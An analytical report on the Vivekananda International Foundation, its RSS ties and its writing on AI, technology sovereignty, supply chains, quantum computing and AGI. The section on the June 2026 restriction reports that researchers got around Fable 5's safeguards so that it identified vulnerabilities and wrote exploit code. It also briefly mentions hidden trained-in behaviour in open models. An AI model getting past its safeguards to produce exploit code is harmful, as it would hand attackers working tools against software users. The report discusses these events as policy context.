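# The Vivekananda International Foundation on AI and India's technology sovereignty

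## The foundation, its authors and its publications

The Vivekananda International Foundation (VIF) is a think tank in New Delhi. It works mostly on national security and foreign policy, and many of its staff and board members are retired soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers. In recent years it has also hosted talks and published articles on artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors, quantum computing and data. Contributors often worry that India depends on American and Chinese companies for essential technology. VIF is small, and it owes much of its prominence to its first director, Ajit Doval, who became Prime Minister Narendra Modi's national security adviser in 2014.

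### Founding and affiliation

The Vivekananda International Foundation (VIF) opened on 1 December 2009. According to VIF's account of the inauguration, the president of the Vivekananda Kendra, P. Parameshwaran, attended the ceremony. The Kendra is a Hindu spiritual and service organisation named after the monk Swami Vivekananda. VIF says on its *About Us* page that it began as a joint effort of security experts, diplomats and philanthropists "under the aegis of the Vivekananda Kendra".

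People have long argued about VIF's politics because of its parent organisation, the Kendra. Eknath Ranade, who founded the Kendra in the 1970s, was a leader of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist volunteer organisation. The RSS is at the centre of the Sangh Parivar, a family of Hindu nationalist organisations that includes Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which has been in power since 2014.

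Doval had run the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, until he retired in 2005. At VIF's opening he promised to encourage young research scholars. In *How Ties With The Think Tanks Vivekananda International Foundation and India Foundation*, an extract from a profile of Doval in the magazine The Caravan, Donthi (2017) reported that he then hired mainly retired security officials and diplomats. In *In the right place*, a June 2014 article for the newspaper Business Standard, Kapur found that VIF had roughly ten scholars on a rotating payroll and an income for 2012-13 of 1.9 crore rupees (19 million rupees, then about 350,000 US dollars). Most of the income came from donations, and the foreign ministry gave a small grant.

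VIF calls itself independent and non-partisan, and its people have denied any link to the RSS or the BJP. K.G. Suresh, then a senior fellow and VIF's editor, told Kapur that it was affiliated only with the Kendra and the Vivekananda Rock Memorial. As evidence, he cited VIF's support for a land exchange with Bangladesh that the Congress-led government wanted and the parliamentary opposition resisted. Seshadri Chari, a former editor of the RSS-linked weekly The Organiser, also denied the connection, as did Doval.

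The evidence for this closeness is uneven. Donthi called the RSS ties "an open secret", but the most direct statements in his article come from unnamed sources, such as an RSS-linked activist who described VIF as "emotionally linked with the Sangh Parivar". An unnamed newspaper editor went further and told Donthi that Doval had run the 2011 anti-corruption protests from VIF. The protests badly damaged the Congress government. VIF did hold a seminar on "black money" that April, and several future leaders of the protests attended. Doval said VIF had no role in the protests, and Prashant Bhushan, an aide to one of those leaders, told Kapur he did not remember VIF bringing them together.

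Other evidence does not depend on an anonymous source. Ranade's portrait hung in the lobby when Kapur visited, and VIF's fellows had published several articles complaining of "Hindu-bashing". VIF's description of its work lists "the demographic invasion from Bangladesh" among the threats its security centre studies. The most telling evidence is the chairman, Swaminathan Gurumurthy, whom Donthi identified as a leader of the Swadeshi Jagaran Manch, an RSS affiliate that campaigns for Indian-made goods and against dependence on foreign companies.

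The academic Anuradha Sajjanhar claims on UEA Politics, a University of East Anglia site, that the BJP itself created VIF in the run-up to the 2009 national election. But Indians voted in the spring and VIF opened in December, and VIF credits the Kendra with founding it. Sajjanhar's *The Double-Sidedness of Hindutva* is more useful, as it draws on a ten-week internship in 2017 and later interviews. It covers a "Chanakya Institute" that is very probably VIF, because the mission statement Sajjanhar quotes matches VIF's. The institute denied direct links to the RSS and BJP, although RSS ideologues held strong positions inside it.

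Both halves of that finding can be true, because a formal denial rules out little. The RSS acknowledges only about three dozen affiliates, but *Seeing The Sangh*, a 2025 database published by The Caravan, traces more than 2,500 organisations to its network. The database treats a shared officer as one sign of an informal link, and Gurumurthy's two roles appear to be an example. On the public evidence, VIF has a parent organisation with RSS roots and a chairman from an RSS affiliate. Nobody has shown that the RSS or the BJP directs what VIF publishes on technology.

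### The people behind the technology work

Technology was a later addition to VIF's research. The six research centres on its *About Us* page cover security, diplomacy, India's neighbours, governance, economics and history, but by June 2014 *Thinking Right*, a report on the think tank in *Open* magazine, listed "technological and scientific studies" among its research areas. Four people matter most to VIF's later work on technology.

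Arvind Gupta has been VIF's director since September 2017. He joined the Indian Foreign Service in 1979, headed the defence ministry's main research institute from 2012 to 2014, and then served as deputy national security adviser under Doval until August 2017. He chairs many of VIF's talks, edits its journal and gives speeches on AI, which he approaches as a question of national power.

Gurumurthy, the chairman, matters more for his economic nationalism than for his writing on AI. Open magazine, which called him an "RSS ideologue", reported that he was on VIF's advisory board in 2014.

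Vijay Kumar Saraswat, a former dean of VIF's technology centre, is the technologist of the group. He trained as an engineer and rose to lead the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the state's weapons laboratories, according to his official profile (2018) by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. In the profile, NITI Aayog credits him with developing liquid-fuelled rocket engines and the Prithvi, Dhanush and Prahaar missiles, and describes him as the principal architect of India's ballistic missile defence programme. He is a member of NITI Aayog, so his recent articles, including one on AI and energy in VIF's journal, are by a serving official.

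Saroj Bishoyi's name appears most often on VIF's AI event reports. He joined the technology centre as a research fellow and is now a senior fellow, according to MCC's *Saroj Bishoyi*, a speaker biography from a conference in Budapest. He specialises in relations between India and the United States. His doctorate, from Jawaharlal Nehru University, dealt with security ties between the two countries, and he worked as a consultant at the foreign ministry. VIF's biography of him lists articles in favour of closer technological ties with Washington. He is the rapporteur for the event reports, which mostly record other people's opinions.

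VIF's director, Arvind Gupta, is easily confused with another Arvind Gupta, the co-founder and head of the Digital India Foundation. That foundation is a separate technology-policy organisation, and its head also writes and speaks about digital sovereignty. In *Arvind Gupta* (2026), an interview by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, he recalled leading the BJP's information technology department from 2010 to 2017 and working on Modi's digital campaign for the 2014 election. VIF's director spent those years in government service and security research. A quotation from "Arvind Gupta" on India's digital future needs a job title to show which man is speaking.

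### Where VIF's views appear

The Vivekananda International Foundation's most formal publication is *National Security*, a quarterly journal that reached its ninth volume in 2026. Gupta is editor-in-chief, and Sujit Dutta, a VIF fellow and retired professor, is editor. AI is a minor subject in the journal. In the four issues of 2026, two articles have AI in their titles: the one on energy by Saraswat and his NITI Aayog colleague Tarak Nath Chell, and one on criminal justice by Vikas Katheria, a senior police officer. The year's first issue dealt largely with ancient Indian civilisation.

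Other AI material comes from a series of science and technology talks. VIF invites an outside expert to speak, an audience of officials, scientists and businesspeople discusses the subject, and a staff member writes a report, usually about a page long. The reports cover subjects such as hypersonic flight, quantum communication, compound semiconductors and food safety. The AI talks are easy to miss because only three reports carry the tag on VIF's *AI* page. One of those is about biotechnology, and a November 2024 talk on quantum computing and AI is missing.

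The Vimarsh lectures are a separate monthly series on current affairs. VIF publishes Gupta's opening speeches at such events as "director's remarks". The website also carries signed commentaries, podcasts and news digests, as its *Commentaries & Articles* page shows. A fortnightly Science and Technology Digest had reached its 54th issue by the end of January 2025. The digests collect news, so they are weak evidence of what anyone at VIF thinks.

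VIF also prepares policy briefs "for limited circulation" among officials, parliamentarians and judges, so its private advice on AI may be fuller than its published work or differ from it.

### Whose view a text gives

These channels differ a good deal in authority. For example, a guest speaker, the director and two outside authors have all addressed India's dealings with foreign technology powers.

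In July 2024 Kundana Kumar Lal, president of the Vitti Foundation, an Indian organisation for AI research and training, spoke in the science and technology series. VIF's event report, which the website credits to Bishoyi, contains the unqualified statement that "US companies control Indian data". Bishoyi did not name the speaker or cite a source. The report combines Lal's talk with the discussion, so the remark may be Lal's or an audience member's. VIF thought the point worth recording, but the remark is very weak evidence about who holds Indian data.

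Lal returned in October 2024 to give a Vimarsh lecture, and Gupta introduced him. In his published remarks, Gupta urged India to invest heavily in AI, write its own standards for AI products and "forge international alliances". Because Gupta spoke as head of VIF, which published the text under his title as director, such speeches are probably the closest thing to an institutional position on AI. But they are short welcome addresses, and nobody seems to have checked this one closely. Gupta dated the government's AI mission, a programme of more than 10,000 crore rupees, to 2018, but the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024.

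Manoj Kewalramani and Amit Kumar of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, wrote for *National Security* in 2026 as outside contributors. They recommended using economic ties with China to speed up growth in India while limiting the security risks. Their article deserves more weight as analysis than either of the other two texts because it develops its argument and makes specific policy proposals. It deserves less weight than they do as a guide to VIF's opinion, because publication in Gupta's journal does not commit VIF to trading with China. Another contributor to the same issue, Abhishek Agarwal of NITI Aayog, attached a note that his opinions were personal.

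Work by staff needs the same care. A commentary signed by Bishoyi gives his own opinion, but his reports on other people's talks record what the speakers said. For example, VIF's report on the November 2024 talk includes a warning about the national-security consequences of advanced AI. That warning comes from the speaker, Srambikal Sudhakaran, a retired air force officer who runs a company called QuGates Technologies. A claim in an event report can be attributed to a speaker if the text links it to that person, and otherwise only to the meeting.

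### Terms

VIF's authors and guests use several words for India's independence in technology, often interchangeably. They mean different things.

Technology sovereignty is a country's ability to build, run and control the technologies it depends on without needing permission from another state or a company. Data sovereignty is narrower and means control over where the data of a country's citizens and institutions is kept and who may use it. A country can have one without the other. If an Indian hospital keeps its records on a server in Mumbai but analyses them with an American model, the data stays in India, but the hospital still needs the American company's consent to keep using the model. *Unleashing Tomorrow* (Bishoyi, 2025), another event report, recorded demands both that India keep its data within the country and that it build its own AI models.

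Strategic autonomy is an older idea from Indian foreign policy, which means keeping the country's decisions free from the pressure of any great power. In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for another Indian think tank, NatStrat, Saraswat (2026) extended it to control over data, algorithms and computing infrastructure, and to the skills needed to govern complex machines. That brings it close to technology sovereignty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, distinguishes the two. It considers complete sovereignty in AI unrealistic for most countries and presents strategic autonomy, or "managed interdependence", as the alternative to relying wholly on the United States or China. In this sense, a country can keep buying foreign technology as long as no single supplier can dictate to it.

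Self-reliance, *atmanirbharta* in Hindi, is the Modi government's policy of replacing critical imports with Indian capability. It is one way to gain autonomy, but it is expensive where India starts far behind. India can also gain autonomy by buying from several competing suppliers, though this does not make it more self-reliant.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. VIF's texts are imprecise about the idea. The report on Lal's July 2024 talk describes general intelligence as AI that will learn from unstructured data, which ordinary language models already did at the time. In his October remarks, Gupta expected "General AI" to push people increasingly out of decision-making, a forecast that does not specify what such a system would have to be able to do.

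## The case against depending on American and Chinese technology

VIF's writers and guests argue against technological dependence in five steps. AI will decide which countries are rich and militarily strong. India is behind in AI. Foreign companies hold India's data, run many of its digital platforms and make the components of its networks. These companies, or their governments, can cut India off, spy on it or profit at its expense. India must therefore build its own technology. The steps come from different people writing for different purposes, and some have much better support than others.

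### Who makes each claim

The first two steps of the argument come mainly from Kundana Kumar Lal's talk in July 2024. According to VIF's event report, participants expected AI to change the economic, military and strategic balance between countries, and automation to open "a significant gap between countries' economies". They also concluded that India lacks its own AI products while China is catching up fast.

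Lal's meeting dealt with foreign control of data, and three outside researchers wrote about foreign control of optical components in VIF's journal. *India and the Geo-Economics of Critical Minerals* (Hangzo, 2024), by VIF associate fellow PK Khup Hangzo, covers the lithium, cobalt and rare earths that electronics makers need. The journal has also carried *Idea of Data and the Virtual World* (Mishra, 2023), by an outside technology writer, and *Technology Ecosystem & National Security* (Suri, 2021), by a physicist. None of the journal's titles from 2021 to 2026 mentions semiconductors, which is surprising because advanced chips are the hardest part of AI to replace.

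Hangzo warned that rivalry between the major powers could interrupt the supply of minerals. With AI, spying is a more immediate worry. In early 2025 India's finance ministry warned against using tools such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on official devices, because confidential data might leak. The Carnegie Endowment mentioned the warning when it announced a panel that was due to include VIF's director. DeepSeek's chatbot sends every question to the company's servers, but the company also publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A ministry could therefore run the same model on its own computers and send nothing to China, though it would still have to check that the developer had not trained hidden behaviour into the model.

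In *AatmaNirbhar Bharat*, a review essay for the journal, Bishoyi (2025) called self-reliance in critical sectors key to making India a developed country by 2047. Participants in Lal's meeting took a milder position, urging India to invest heavily in AI but also to work with international partners.

### Lal's talk and its proposals

Lal's subject was an "AI Growth and Readiness Initiative", and Arvind Gupta, VIF's director, chaired the discussion. According to VIF's report, China uses data to train AI, while American companies control India's data.

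The claim about India is vague and unsourced. Storing an Indian bank's records does not give an American cloud company the right to train a model on them. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American courts can order the company to hand over data it keeps abroad. That is a good reason to worry about surveillance, but it does little to explain why India has so few AI products, since language models learn largely from public text, which Indian companies can also collect.

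The report later offers a better explanation: bureaucratic control, a lack of interest from private companies, and the emigration of skilled people. India would still have these problems if every foreign supplier left. They weaken the case for keeping foreign companies out and strengthen the case for spending on research and training.

The meeting's proposals included a plan for AI in schools, universities and industry, with milestones and funding. They also included innovation hubs across the country and laws against biased or unethical uses of AI. The report gives no sums or dates. It also records a worry that regulators would fall behind the technology and a complaint that the wealthy get too much of the benefit.

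Participants at the meeting suggested using AI to develop drugs based on traditional Indian medicine. They also thought India could lead the world in AI ethics by developing its own system of values for AI and drawing on Indian heritage. But the report does not name any value that Indian AI should have and foreign AI lacks. Developers would need to know which values are meant, because they shape a model's behavior by training it on written principles or rated sample answers. India would also need either its own models or enough influence over foreign developers to change theirs. It would therefore have to reduce the dependence that participants complained about before it could carry out the ethics proposal.

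### Sanskrit as a language for AI

The meeting also proposed research into Sanskrit as a language for "AI communication". Enthusiasm for Sanskrit in computing goes back at least to 1985, when Rick Briggs, a researcher at NASA, pointed out in *AI Magazine* that ancient Indian grammarians had analysed sentences in much the same way that AI researchers represented knowledge. At the time, many AI programs followed hand-written rules, so a language with a precise and complete grammar looked attractive.

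To train a language model, a developer splits a huge amount of text into short pieces called tokens, and the model tries to predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The model learns grammar in the process. It can handle the irregularities of English because it was trained on so much English, and the amount and variety of text matter far more than how regular the rules are.

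Fewer than 25,000 Indians gave Sanskrit as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, and little Sanskrit text deals with software, modern medicine or contract law. Neighbouring words also merge in writing, and writers form very long compounds, so the same word appears in many different forms in the text a model processes.

Programmers could still put the grammar to smaller uses, such as generating practice sentences or checking a model's output, which would help scholars of Sanskrit manuscripts. If "AI communication" means messages between AI systems, those systems already exchange English and computer code without trouble. Researchers could run a fair experiment by training two small models on the same texts, one in Sanskrit and one in Hindi, and asking both the same questions, but VIF's report cites no such experiment. Developers are short of material even in India's widely spoken languages.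 Tech Policy Press, an American publication, lists a lack of multilingual data among the obstacles to Indian models. Collecting more data in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali would help far more people than work on Sanskrit would.

### Components, energy and trade with China

VIF's journal has better evidence about hardware. *Building a Trusted Photonics Ecosystem for India* (Bhattacharya, Verma and Ghosh, 2026) reports that India imports more than 70 per cent of its optical fibre preforms, the glass rods from which factories draw fibre, and nearly all its optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Most of these parts come from China and other sources that the paper calls unverified. India's rural broadband, 5G networks, power grid and military communications all need them.

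The paper puts some of the blame on India's own rules. Courts and customs officials have treated active optical components as "parts" or "raw materials", so importers pay no duty and Indian manufacturers have less reason to compete. The paper also warns that a supplier could build defects into fibre that would appear only years after installation.

The import figures show how exposed India is and are the most useful numbers in VIF's material on technology, but they are not evidence of sabotage. Duties would also make the networks more expensive to build. VIF gave space to the authors' own campaign. All three work at the Centre for Digital Economy Policy Research, a separate organisation, and two had already made the case in a trade magazine, in Bhattacharya, Khanna and Ghosh (2026), *Trusted photonics*.

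In *Energy Security and AI in India*, Saraswat and Chell (2026) present AI as both a way to reduce India's heavy reliance on imported fossil fuels and a new burden on its energy system. They expect AI to forecast demand, manage the grid, predict equipment failures and fit in more renewable power. But data centres use more and more electricity, and India also faces cyberattacks and depends on others for critical minerals. They recommend AI as part of a "self reliant" energy strategy. However, a grid operator that ran its network with an American model would replace some dependence on oil and gas exporters with dependence on a software company.

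Kewalramani and Kumar of Takshashila, who favour selective economic ties with China, are much less hostile to foreign suppliers. In *Self-Strengthening First* (2026), they accept that economic policy and national security are now hard to separate, and they propose specific measures on trade, investment and global governance. Their advice on a Chinese transceiver is hard to reconcile with that of Bhattacharya and colleagues, whose article appeared in the same issue. The transceiver is a cheap input for a growing economy but also a possible weak point in a military network, so a sensible policy might allow it in an office building and exclude it from an army headquarters.

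### An Indian language model, layer by layer

Tech Policy Press points out that people use "sovereign AI" to mean control of data centres, data, models, computing power or skilled workers. To see how these differ, suppose a company in Bengaluru trains a language model for Hindi and Tamil speakers and runs it in an Indian data centre.

An Indian company that trains AI models almost certainly uses foreign chips. Most developers train on graphics processors designed by Nvidia in California and made in Taiwan, and they program them with Nvidia's software. Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) lists computing power, software frameworks and AI platforms among India's foreign dependencies. If Washington banned chip sales to India, the company's existing chips would keep working, but it could not buy more or replace those that failed.

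The optical equipment in data centres is mostly foreign too. Training an AI model divides the work among many processors that constantly exchange results, and in a large data centre much of this traffic passes through transceivers and fibre. Indian alternatives are at an early stage. In April 2026 a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras launched tools for designing optical circuits on silicon chips. The government's Digital India website called this a milestone in "technology sovereignty". The technology journalist Saba Aafreen reported that the centre relies on SilTerra, a manufacturer in Malaysia, for fabrication.

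Power is the layer where India depends least on other countries. Coal generates most of India's electricity, and most of that coal is mined in India. The imports that worry Saraswat and Chell matter more for transport and industry, which use most of the oil.

The company would gather data from web pages, books and recordings from many countries, with a good deal of it in English because text in Indian languages is scarce. Once the company has copied the data, no foreign government can take it back.

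An Indian company that trains a model from scratch owns the weights. Downloading a foreign model with published weights and training it further on Indian text costs much less. In both cases the weights are stored in India, and nobody abroad can switch the model off. But a company that only adapts foreign models has to wait for a foreign developer to publish the next one.

So the company could keep its model running for years after a cut-off, though it would gradually fall behind. An Indian company that rents an American model over the internet could lose it the same day.

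### The June 2026 restriction

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of the most advanced AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted partners in cybersecurity could use Mythos 5.

At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic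 could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. By Anthropic's account, the order came after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter to block the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. *US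 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Indian advocates of self-reliance reacted within a day. Tejasvi Surya, a BJP member of parliament, said that the United States had acted "overnight, without notice" and that India had to build its own AI, according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, drew a similar lesson in IANS's *US AI export restrictions show technology is ultimate weapon* (2026). Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, was still warning of a "digital colony" that November, in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Vembu and Raghavan may well be right, but both co-founded companies that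 would gain if Indians bought Indian software.

Surya described the speed of the order correctly. The order showed that Washington can cut off every Indian user from an American model within hours, without consulting India. It is the strongest evidence so far for VIF's claim that suppliers can deny access, but much weaker evidence that the United States would use this power to coerce India. The order applied to all foreigners, it followed a report of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so few Indian services can have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

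### Autonomy or bargaining power

India's government asked the United States to guarantee access to American AI. On 25 June S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, said that India needed protection from abrupt cut-offs before it could build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). Seth's *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (2026) reports that the Indian government said the United States had promised continued access. But days later, Indian government sources said that the United States still wanted some restrictions before wide distribution, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

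Many analysts think bargaining of this kind is more realistic than autonomy. "No country is fully sovereign in AI", the policy researcher Maya Sherman told Shaastra in its *Sovereign AI* series. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories for its best chips. Kapoor and Saad (2026) wrote in India's *Economic Times* that AI sovereignty was achievable only in the long run, and warned that isolation would not fill India's gaps in semiconductors, models or data centres. *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (Palit and Kaur, 2026) recommended combining public and private investment, open-source collaboration and gradual development. Its publisher, the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS), describes this as a way to become a credible AI power without copying the leading countries' expensive methods.

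Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, has a more optimistic version of the objection. He wants India to be the world's "use-case capital" for AI, according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026). On this view, India can become rich by applying AI well, whoever makes it. Many countries have gained a great deal from computers they did not design.

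Few of VIF's authors ask for full autonomy, so they can answer much of this. Saraswat's article for NatStrat recommended "selective autonomy", which combines domestic capabilities with foreign partnerships. VIF's journal has also published writers who openly advocate partnership. In *The United States And India*, Joseph and Chaudhuri (2021), both then at Carnegie India, urged the American and Indian governments to invest in their digital ties as they had earlier invested in defence.

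Their better reply is that bargaining works only for a country that has an alternative. Krishnan could ask for a promise in June, but India had no domestic model as good as the ones it had lost. Its large market did not protect it either, since Anthropic's American customers also lost access. A domestic model a year or two behind the best could keep a hospital's records system or a government helpline working through a cut-off, and it would let India refuse bad terms. Copies of good open models on Indian servers would provide some of this protection cheaply. Factories for advanced chips would cost far more and take many years.

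The reply is least convincing for cyber defence. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. If attackers had a model that good and Indian defenders had only a fallback two years older, the fallback would not be enough. India would have to negotiate access to the best foreign models.

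## Artificial general intelligence, quantum computing and war

VIF's most alarming text on AI is its report on a talk about quantum AI, the use of quantum computers for AI tasks. Srambikal Sudhakaran, the retired wing commander who runs QuGates Technologies, gave the talk on 19 November 2024, and Arvind Gupta, VIF's director, chaired the session. The report, which VIF published in February 2025, describes one country or company taking control of communications and decisions across the world, whereas other VIF guests worry that a foreign supplier might cut India off.

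### The Sudhakaran talk

Saroj Bishoyi, who wrote the report, credited two points directly to Sudhakaran. The first was that Indian debate deals almost entirely with narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. The second was that India therefore needs a national doctrine on AGI and its own AGI, or it may lose its digital sovereignty. Bishoyi introduced much of the rest with phrases such as "it was pointed out", so some of it may have come from the audience.

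The argument is that the major powers and their technology companies are racing to reach AGI through quantum AI, and that whoever gets there first will dominate the world and take "pre-emptive measures" to stop anyone else from following. In this account, the winner's systems would find weaknesses in older weapons and disable them remotely, making nuclear weapons, missiles, submarines and warships obsolete. Countries without AGI would become mere consumers of other people's intelligence and end up "digitally enslaved", with outsiders watching and manipulating their citizens.

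VIF's report says the AI race is won at "AGI singularity", but defines the term as ordinary AGI. Most writers use "singularity" to mean a runaway process in which AI keeps designing better AI. A machine as capable as a good engineer would be enormously valuable, but it would not automatically let its owner rule the world. A runaway process might, but the report does not explain how AGI would lead to one.

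Participants wanted a National Commission on Digital Super Intelligence to guide development, a national strategy for quantum AI, and a national mission to research AGI built on quantum technology. The aim would be "quantum supremacy and AGI supremacy". They also asked the government for money and simpler regulation, and proposed an Indian social media project with a peer-to-peer alternative to Twitter.

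The report gives no budget, timetable or membership for any of this. It does not mention the National Quantum Mission, which the Indian cabinet had approved in April 2023 with about 6,000 crore rupees. It also does not mention Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter that closed four months before the talk. Sudhakaran runs a technology company, so he may benefit from the spending.

### What quantum computers can speed up

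An ordinary computer stores data in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. A full description of 50 qubits takes about a quadrillion weights, but measuring the qubits gives only one result, at random, with a probability that depends on the weights. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the weights of the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for certain kinds of problem. VIF's report repeats the popular idea that quantum computers are simply faster at processing vast amounts of data, which stems from the huge number of weights but overlooks these limits on using them.

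One of them is search. Suppose one item in a trillion is the right answer, and the only way to find it is to test items. An ordinary computer needs about 500 billion tests on average. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm starts with equal weights on all the items. Each step flips the sign of the right answer's weight and then reflects every weight about the average, which makes the right answer slightly more likely. With N items, the right answer becomes almost certain after about π/4 × √N steps, or about 800,000 steps for a trillion items.

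In practice the gain is smaller, because quantum steps are slow. If each took a thousandth of a second, the search would last about 13 minutes. An ordinary processor making a billion tests a second would finish in about eight minutes. A thousand ordinary processors could split the work and finish in half a second, while a thousand quantum computers would be only about 32 times faster than one. The quantum computer does relatively better on bigger searches. But Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better than Grover's when the problem has no structure.

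Peter Shor's algorithm, from 1994, gives a far larger gain on a narrower problem. RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, is secure only because nobody can quickly find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. Shor turned that problem into a search for a repeating pattern, which a quantum computer can find quickly.

Factoring 15 shows how it works. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5, which are the two primes. An ordinary computer could not find the length of the pattern for a 600-digit number in any practical time.

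The report is right that quantum computers could be used to attack communications. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. No existing machine had nearly that many qubits, but the estimate in 2019 was 20 million. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a powerful enough quantum computer.

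In August 2024, three months before the talk, the American standards agency NIST published cryptographic standards designed to resist quantum attack. They run on ordinary computers and don't require AGI. Moving India's banks, ministries and armed forces to such methods would be slow and dull, but it would deal with the best-established threat in the report.

### The missing link between quantum computing and AGI

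According to VIF's report, a synergy of quantum hardware and evolutionary algorithms called "QAI Resonance" might lead to conscious machines. The term does not seem to be established in any field of research, and the report cites no source for it. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of candidate solutions, keeps the best ones and repeats. A quantum computer might speed up parts of this process, but nobody has shown why a faster search would become conscious. The nearest scientific idea is Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's hypothesis that quantum processes inside neurons produce consciousness. Most neuroscientists doubt this hypothesis, which is about brains rather than computers.

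The evidence that quantum computing could lead to AGI is hardly better. Researchers have designed quantum algorithms for machine learning, and in theory some are much faster than ordinary ones. But many assume that the data is already in quantum form, and loading it can use up all the time saved. In 2018 Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers that removed most of the speed advantage of a quantum method for recommending products. Quantum computers are poorly suited to training language models, because they are slow to load data and the models learn from trillions of tokens.

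The report is also inconsistent about which comes first, claiming both that quantum AI will produce AGI and that general AI will design quantum computers. There is more evidence for the second claim. The day after the talk, Google DeepMind published AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers.

The major advances in AI since then have come on ordinary chips. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent on *ARC-AGI-2*, a test of abstract reasoning, when Chollet and colleagues published it in May 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

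AI on ordinary chips has even weakened a code designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years when the model found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about 100,000 US dollars. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed it, so no real system was at risk. Still, Indian officials would be acting too late if they waited for a large quantum computer before considering the security of their codes.

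### Would the first to reach AGI shut out everyone else?

The prediction of domination depends little on quantum computing, since an AGI running on ordinary chips could give its owner the same advantages.

In late 2026 no company has a large lead in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google is close behind. The best Chinese open models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind the American models.

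Followers can catch up because they read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that one American official thought distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. But distillation works only if the leader lets outsiders use its best model. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold much stronger models than the ones they sell. Public rankings may therefore understate how far ahead the leaders are.

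The best argument for a runaway winner is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI. If a leader with a three-month advantage began doing research twice as fast as its rival, it would be 15 months ahead a year later.

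The rival would have AI helpers too, though, only a few months older. The gap would widen dramatically only if the latest model were far more useful for research than the one before, or if the rival lacked chips. Chips are a constraint for China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. But AI cannot yet do the most creative research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

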